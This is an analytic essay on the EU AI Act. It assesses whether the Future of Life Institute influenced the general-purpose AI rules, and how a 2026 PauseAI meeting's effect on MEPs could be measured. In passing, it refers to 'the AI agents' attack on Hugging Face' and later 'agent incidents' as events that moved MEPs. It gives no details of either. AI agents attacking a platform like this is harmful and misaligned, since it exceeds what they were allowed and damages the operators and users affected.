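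Jones's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) ran the headline "France backs major FLI position". The documents support this claim, which is about agreement rather than influence. The institute's paper of the same month, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), cannot have shaped the French text, because it makes recommendations on Articles 4a to 4c, which France had just written. The institute also reports that it advised the EU presidency in 2022. France and the Czech Republic both held the presidency that year, and the Czechs later dropped the direct duties that France had introduced.

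ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation, but it came too late to explain the early steps. OpenAI released it more than six months after France's text, when governments had nearly finished the Council's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). It explains the next stage much better. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, 2024) describes ChatGPT's popularity as a surprise to EU legislators in 2023, when they wrote the rules for foundation models. The evidence is therefore stronger that the institute helped put general-purpose AI on the agenda than that it brought about the duties on systemic risk. The two causes also overlap in 2023, because the pause letter would have attracted far less attention if millions of people had not just tried ChatGPT.

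The Council presidencies may have acted for their own reasons. Slovenia first put general-purpose systems into the draft to exempt them. If the institute's 2021 paper prompted that, its first visible effect was the opposite of what the institute wanted. Slovenia's article weakened the Act, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* that it also created a category on which lawmakers could later impose duties without burdening other AI. France used the category this way six months later. It is unclear whether French officials took the idea from the institute, from critics such as Lilian Edwards, or from their own reading about GPT-3.

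Other researchers wanted the same result for different reasons. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* names Timnit Gebru among the researchers behind its policy brief of April 2023. The brief had 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk, should not be excluded*. Gebru had just criticised the pause letter, so MEPs could support duties for general-purpose models without sharing the Future of Life Institute's view of the danger. The brief came too late to explain France's text, but it is a serious alternative explanation for Parliament's position of June 2023.

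The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that MEPs made up their own minds. In late 2022, Brando Benifei joined a panel on general-purpose AI with Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Kilian Gross, head of the Commission's AI unit (*FLI November 2022 Newsletter*, 2022). The host, Dentons Global Advisors, is a consultancy that FLI has paid for lobbying work. By April 2023, Benifei was promising rules for foundation models. The panel may have helped persuade him, or he may have accepted the invitation because he was already interested.

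The institute's requests also had mixed results. Its July recommendations, *AI Act Trilogues* (2023), covered the definition of general-purpose AI, third-party assessments and the AI Office. The law covers general-purpose models and the AI Office exists, but Parliament had already proposed both in June. The institute mostly did not get what it requested beyond Parliament's proposals, and companies may still test their own models.

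"Helped shape" is a modest claim, and the record from 2021 and 2022 makes it plausible, but that record does not show that the law would have lacked these duties without the institute. The best place to look for evidence of that would be the French presidency's correspondence and working papers from early 2022. Researchers could request these documents under freedom-of-information laws, as Perrigo did with the Commission's records on OpenAI, and interview the officials who drafted Articles 4a to 4c.

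### Did the February 2026 meeting change what MEPs did?

MEPs talked much more about dangerous AI after PauseAI's meeting on 23 February 2026 than before it. A simple before-and-after comparison would give the meeting credit for everything that happened next, including Anthropic's release of Mythos and the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. A fairer comparison subtracts the change among similar MEPs who stayed away:

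effect = (change among MEPs who attended) − (change among similar MEPs who did not)

In an invented example, the MEPs who attended the meeting each mentioned loss of control twice in the six months before it and six times in the six months after. Their colleagues went from one mention each to five. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute four extra mentions per MEP to the meeting. A fairer estimate subtracts the colleagues' increase, which was also four, and leaves no effect.

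To make this comparison, a researcher would need a full list of who attended, which PauseAI has not published, and records of speeches, questions and votes from well before the meeting. The researcher should decide in advance what counts as a change, because anyone who searches 720 MEPs' records afterwards will find some apparent change. The comparison group must also resemble those who attended. Benifei had signed the appeal for red lines five months before the meeting, so he cannot be counted as someone it persuaded. If those who attended passed the arguments on to colleagues, the comparison would understate the meeting's effect.

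There was little time to observe any effect of the meeting before other events interfered. A committee was debating Mythos by 6 May, ten weeks after the meeting, and committees and groups can take that long just to agree on a text.

The evidence for Mythos's influence is more direct. Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing about the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, and speakers in both May debates named it. Their worries about hackers and European dependence fit a model that finds security flaws, and have little to do with PauseAI's demand for a pause. In the autumn, MEPs who wanted the Commission to use its powers referred to the agent incidents. Axel Voss, whose public position has changed more than most, is not among the four MEPs PauseAI quotes from its meeting.

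The meeting may still have prepared a few MEPs to take the later incidents seriously, or given them contacts to call when the news broke. MEPs repeating arguments from the meeting would be better evidence of its influence than a rise in concern. If an MEP had later repeated Stuart Russell's range of 10 to 50 per cent, or Maxime Fournes's point about Dutch lithography machines, the source would be fairly easy to guess. No such case has come to light.

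If more MEPs want to attend PauseAI's next event than there are seats, PauseAI could measure the event's effect by drawing lots for the invitations and comparing the questions and votes of those who won and lost the draw over the following months. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran a similar experiment in New Mexico in 2008. They sent randomly chosen state legislators the results of opinion polls from their own districts, and those legislators voted more in line with their constituents than the ones who did not receive the results.
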